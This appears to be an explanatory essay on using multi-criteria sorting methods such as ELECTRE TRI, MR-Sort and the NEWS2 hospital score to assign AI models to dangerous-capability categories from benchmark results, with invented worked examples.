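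Before adding a benchmark, the company should also ask whether it covers a new route to harm. If the benchmark tests an ability already on the list, the company can average its score with the existing ones, provided they share a sensible unit, and count the result once. If it tests for a danger that no other benchmark covers, it should have its own threshold. Some models will then immediately move up a category. For some of them, the old category will already have been wrong, as the ratings were for rivers that contained forever chemicals before anyone had to test for them.

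## ELECTRE TRI: sorting by weighted vote with a veto

Under the European river rule, one bad result is enough to lower a river's class. A milder rule would decide the class by a vote among the indicators, and a single indicator could overrule the others only when its result is very bad. Decision analysts have studied such rules since the 1970s, in a field called multi-criteria sorting.

Multiple criteria sorting methods assign objects to predefined, ordered categories using several criteria that may conflict. *Multiple Criteria Sorting models and methods. Part I* (Belahcène, Mousseau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Coface, a French credit insurer that rates countries in eight categories of risk. Every method must avoid putting an object in a lower category than another object that it equals or beats on every criterion.

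The best-known method, ELECTRE TRI, dates from 1992. ELECTRE is an acronym from the French for "elimination and choice expressing reality". Belahcène and colleagues cite a review of 164 papers on sorting, almost half of which use outranking. An object outranks a standard if it is at least as good on enough criteria and not far worse on any. Most of the outranking methods in the review are variants or extensions of ELECTRE TRI.

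### How the vote works

Some schools and universities already use a simple version. The pass mark in each subject is 10 out of 20. A student who misses it in one or two subjects still passes the year, as long as no mark is below 8. Each subject has one vote, a student can lose two votes and still pass, and any mark below 8 is a veto.

ELECTRE TRI adds unequal votes and partial votes for near misses. For each benchmark, a company would choose

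- a threshold for each boundary between two categories
- a weight, which is the benchmark's number of votes
- an indifference margin *q*, the largest shortfall that costs nothing
- a preference margin *p*, the shortfall at which the benchmark's whole vote is lost
- a veto margin *v*, the shortfall that blocks the category outright.

*ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) calls a criterion's weight its "voting power". Unlike a weight in an average, it doesn't set how much of a gain on one benchmark makes up for a loss on another, so the benchmarks don't need a common unit.

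The steps below follow Mousseau, Slowinski and Zielniewicz, in *ELECTRE TRI 2.0a Methodological Guide and User's Manual*. Let *x* be the number of points by which a model falls short of a threshold. The benchmark's vote, *c*, is 1 if *x* is at most *q* and 0 if *x* is at least *p*. In between,

*c* = (*p* − *x*) ÷ (*p* − *q*)

The weighted average of these votes is the *concordance*, *C*. Each benchmark also has a *discordance*, *d*, which measures how strongly a bad score counts against the model. It is 0 if *x* is at most *p* and 1 if *x* is at least *v*. In between,

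*d* = (*x* − *p*) ÷ (*v* − *p*)

The *credibility* of the claim that the model reaches the boundary starts at *C*. For every benchmark whose discordance is greater than *C*, the analyst multiplies it by

(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *C*)

A discordance of 1 therefore reduces the credibility to zero, while a discordance below *C* has no effect. The model reaches the boundary if the credibility is at least λ (lambda), a cut-off normally set between 0.5 and 1. The default in Prombo, in the free software *Electre_tri*, is 0.75.

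### One model and four benchmarks

All the numbers in this example are invented. Category 2 starts at 40 on every benchmark and category 3 at 70. The margins are *q* = 5, *p* = 10 and *v* = 30, and λ is 0.75. The table compares one model with the boundary at 70.

| Benchmark | Weight | Score | Shortfall | Vote | Discordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 3 | 90 | None | 1 | 0 |
| Coding | 3 | 78 | None | 1 | 0 |
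| Biology | 2 | 64 | 6 | (10 − 6) ÷ 5 = 0.8 | 0 |
| Planning | 2 | 44 | 26 | 0 | (26 − 10) ÷ 20 = 0.8 |

The concordance is

(3 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.76

That would be just enough without the veto. But the discordance on planning, 0.8, is greater than 0.76, so the credibility falls to

0.76 × (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 0.63

The model doesn't reach the boundary at 70. It meets the boundary at 40 on every benchmark, so its credibility there is 1 and it goes into category 2.

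A weighted average with the same weights would instead put this model in category 3, because its mean is 72. A second model that scores 64 on all four benchmarks has a lower mean, but ELECTRE TRI puts it in category 3 because it gets 0.8 of every vote and has no discordance. The method favors models with even scores over those with uneven ones.

The second model also shows that the margins lower the thresholds in practice. A model with the same score on every benchmark needs only 63.75 points on each to enter a category with a nominal threshold of 70. A company that doesn't want this has to shrink the margins or raise the threshold.

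Mousseau and colleagues say the margins should reflect how imprecise the data are, and AI companies can estimate part of that imprecision. On a benchmark with 100 independent tasks, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so an indifference margin of 5 points seems reasonable. The veto margin can't be set this way, because it depends on how bad a weakness has to be before it matters.

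### Two procedures, two categories

The calculation above uses what the manual calls the pessimistic procedure, which starts at the highest boundary and works down until it finds one the model reaches. The optimistic procedure starts at the lowest boundary and works up until it finds one that is clearly above the model. To test for this, the analyst swaps the roles and checks whether the boundary matches the model's scores.

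The boundary at 70 easily matches the model on biology and planning. It is 8 points behind on coding, for a vote of 0.4, and 20 points behind on hacking, for no vote and a discordance of 0.5. The concordance is

(3 × 0 + 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.52

The discordance is too small to reduce the 0.52, but that is already below the cutoff of 0.75, so the boundary at 70 is not clearly above the model. The boundary at 40 is not clearly above it either, because it is 50 points behind the model on hacking. The optimistic procedure therefore puts the model in category 3.

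Neither the model nor the boundary at 70 reaches the other, so analysts call the pair incomparable. According to Mousseau and colleagues, the two procedures disagree only when an object is incomparable with at least one boundary. Both would put a model that scored 55 on everything in category 2. In the manual's example, one procedure puts an object with scores of 28, 35, 70, 90 and 95 in the lowest of three categories, and the other puts it in the highest.

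A gap between the procedures is therefore a useful warning that one category can't describe the model well. METR's wide confidence intervals can also leave a category undecided, but more testing would narrow those, whereas it won't close this gap if the model really is excellent at hacking and poor at planning.

The names "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are misleading on a scale of dangerous abilities. The optimistic procedure never gives a lower category than the pessimistic one, so it is the more cautious choice for safeguards.

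### How easily the category changes

Under the pessimistic procedure, any one of these changes would move the invented model from category 2 to category 3:

- Reducing the weight of planning from 2 to 1 raises the concordance to 7.6 ÷ 9 = 0.84. The discordance of 0.8 is now too small to matter.
- Lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.6 makes the existing credibility of 0.63 sufficient.
- Widening the veto margin from 30 to 40 reduces the discordance on planning to 16 ÷ 30 = 0.53, so the credibility stays at 0.76.

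Narrowing the veto margin to 25 has the opposite effect. The shortfall of 26 then blocks category 3 completely, whatever the cut-off.

The table gives the credibility for each combination of veto margin and planning weight.

| Veto margin | Planning weight 1 | Planning weight 2 | Planning weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Combined with cut-offs of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, these make 27 possible settings. The model is in category 3 under 8 of them and in category 2 under the other 19.

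Belahcène and colleagues describe two ways to report this kind of analysis. In the first, a category is *possible* if at least one acceptable setting produces it and *necessary* if they all do. Here categories 2 and 3 are possible and neither is necessary. The second is to sample many settings at random and report how often each category comes up, which here would be roughly 30% for category 3.

I would trust the list of possible categories more than the percentage. Removing the 0.9 cut-off raises the percentage to 44% (8 out of 18), although the model hasn't changed. Belahcène and colleagues make the same criticism, that the probabilities depend on an arbitrary choice of which settings to sample and how often.

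Overlapping benchmarks can also change the result, because the ability they both measure is counted twice. If the company added a second hacking benchmark with a weight of 3 and the model scored 90 on it too, the concordance would be 10.6 ÷ 13 = 0.82. The model would enter category 3 even if the new benchmark added no new information about it.

### Simpler settings

With no veto and no margins, a model reaches a boundary when the benchmarks it passes have a large enough share of the votes. Analysts call this version MR-Sort (majority rule sorting). With four equally weighted benchmarks, a model must pass at least three if λ = 0.75 and all four if λ = 1.

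The optimistic procedure with λ = 1 gives the any-one rule instead. A boundary is then clearly above a model only if none of the model's scores exceeds it, so one score above the boundary is enough to pass it. For the earlier example profile of 95, 75 and 10, the pessimistic procedure gives category 1 and the optimistic procedure gives category 3. When the two procedures disagree, the disagreement is a milder form of the conflict between the all-must-pass and any-one rules.

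But weighted votes can't express every sensible rule. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, studies a more general version in which the company lists the combinations of benchmarks that are enough for a category. Irregular's method needs a list like this because it has separate routes to a threat. Suppose that benchmarks A and B together complete one route, C and D complete another, and no other pair is enough. No set of weights can represent this rule. The weights of A and B would have to add up to at least λ, as would those of C and D, so all four would total at least 2λ. But the weights of A and C would have to add up to less than λ, as would those of B and D, so the same four would total less than 2λ.

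### A veto that works the other way

The veto in the pessimistic procedure lets one very poor score keep a model out of a high category. That makes sense if an attack requires every skill on the list, as OpenAI argues cyberattacks do. If one skill is dangerous by itself, a company needs a rule that lets one very high score keep a model out of a low category.

The optimistic procedure already does this, because a boundary can't be clearly above a model that beats it by the veto margin on any benchmark. Suppose a model scores 95 on hacking and 10 on the other three benchmarks, with the original settings. The pessimistic procedure puts it in category 1 because of the three low scores, while the optimistic procedure puts it in category 3. For a threat that requires only hacking, category 3 is the better result.

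*Integrating large positive and negative performance differences into multicriteria majority-rule sorting models* (Meyer and Olteanu, 2017) extends MR-Sort to account for large positive differences. It pairs the veto with a "dictator", a criterion that can decide the category in the object's favor. A company that used both would have to decide in advance which one wins when a model scores 95 on one benchmark and 10 on another. On a safety scale, the dictator should probably win, unless the same threat also requires the skill with the low score.

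### NEWS2, a total with an alarm for one reading

British hospitals use a scoring system in which staff add up points and also react to a single extreme result. The Royal College of Physicians released the National Early Warning Score in 2012 to help staff notice when a patient is getting worse, and updated it as NEWS2 in 2017. Under the College's *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), staff give up to 3 points for each of seven items, including pulse, temperature and breathing rate, with more points for more abnormal readings.

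The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sets these categories of risk:

| Result | Clinical risk |
|---|---|
| Total of 0–4 | Low |
| 3 points on any one item | Low–medium |
| Total of 5–6 | Medium |
| Total of 7 or more | High |

Two invented patients each have a total of 3. The first breathes 26 times a minute (3 points) and is otherwise normal. The second breathes 22 times a minute (2 points) and has a pulse of 100 (1 point). Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), staff must check the first patient at least every hour, and the nurse must inform the medical team. Staff have to check the second only every four to six hours, and the nurse decides whether to do more.

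One extreme reading therefore keeps a patient out of the lowest category but doesn't put them in the highest. An AI company could likewise require an expert review after one very high benchmark score, without immediately applying the strictest safeguards.

There is some evidence that the total matters more. *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, a 2015 paper in *Resuscitation*, tested the original version. It compared the risk of serious outcomes within 24 hours for sets of readings with the same total, with and without a 3 on one item. The total was better than a single high score at separating patients by risk. The extra alarm can still be useful because missing a sick patient can do serious harm, but each additional alarm takes up staff time.

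### Where the weights come from

Ersek Uyanık and Belahcène and colleagues both call it bad practice to set the weights by asking experts how important each benchmark is, because the answer has no clear meaning until the expert knows how the method will use it. For example, a weight of 30% in an average differs from 30% of the votes.

It is better to ask about specific cases, such as whether a model should be in category 3 if it just reaches the thresholds for hacking and coding but narrowly misses those for biology and planning. If the answer is yes, a model that also passes biology must qualify too, so nobody has to ask about that case.

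Even so, the number of questions grows quickly. Suppose the experts' real rule is "any three of four benchmarks". The analyst needs 10 questions to confirm that each of the four groups of three is enough and that each of the six pairs isn't. A rule of "any four of six" takes 35. Ersek Uyanık names the number and difficulty of the questions as the main obstacle to using such methods in practice.

Another option is to have a computer search for the weights that best reproduce past decisions. In experiments by Mousseau and colleagues, twice as many decisions as criteria were enough to infer the weights when everything else was fixed. That would be eight past decisions for four benchmarks. Their software also picks out decisions that don't fit, so the experts can reconsider them.

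This could help a company check whether its experts have been consistent. But if they have been too lenient, as the famine analysts seem to have been, the inferred weights will reproduce their leniency. And when there are few decisions, many different settings usually fit them equally well.

### Twenty-five numbers to choose

Ersek Uyanık counts 3*n* + *np* + 1 settings in the full method for *n* criteria and *p* categories, or 25 for the invented example. MR-Sort needs only 13: four weights, eight thresholds and the cut-off.

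With so many settings, a company could easily tune the result to a model's known scores, and each choice may look reasonable by itself. The company should therefore publish the settings before testing and reclassify older models whenever it changes the settings, as it should when it changes the list of benchmarks.

The method is also hard to explain. Anyone can understand the school rule and check whether a student passed, but far fewer people could explain why, when the concordance is 0.76, a discordance of 0.8 lowers the credibility and one of 0.75 does not. I think this is a serious drawback for a decision that could delay a release or require a notice to a regulator. The partial votes and vetoes prevent a tiny change in one score from having a large effect on the credibility, but a tiny difference in credibility can still change the category at the final cut-off.

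Figueira and colleagues consider ELECTRE methods better suited to problems with more than five criteria, up to about a dozen. With three or four benchmarks, a company could instead list which combinations of results are enough for each category.

*Handling imprecise and missing evaluations in multi-criteria majority-rule sorting* extends a simpler form of the method to missing results by allowing an object to belong to several neighboring categories. Suppose the invented model had no planning score, and the company used no veto or margins. A zero on planning would put the model in category 2 and a 70 would put it in category 3, so the result would be "2 or 3". With the original margins and veto, a zero would put it in category 1, so all three categories would be possible.

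### No published use on AI benchmarks

No published work seems to use ELECTRE TRI or MR-Sort to sort AI models into capability categories. The nearest work uses the analytic hierarchy process, an older method that gets weights by comparing criteria in pairs and then adds up the weighted scores. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) uses a version of it to evaluate language models. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) instead has language models carry out the process, on legal decisions and university rankings.

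A company could start by trying MR-Sort with small margins on models it has already classified. Suppose OpenAI had set pass marks of 90% on CVE-Bench, with an indifference margin of 5 points, and 75% on Cyber Range. GPT-5.2-Codex would then have received CVE-Bench's full vote with 87%, as would GPT-5.3-Codex with 90%. But if models had to pass every benchmark, GPT-5.2-Codex's 53% on Cyber Range would still have kept it out of the High category. Both models would have stayed in the same categories, but because of a 27-point gap between them on Cyber Range instead of a 3-point gap on CVE-Bench.
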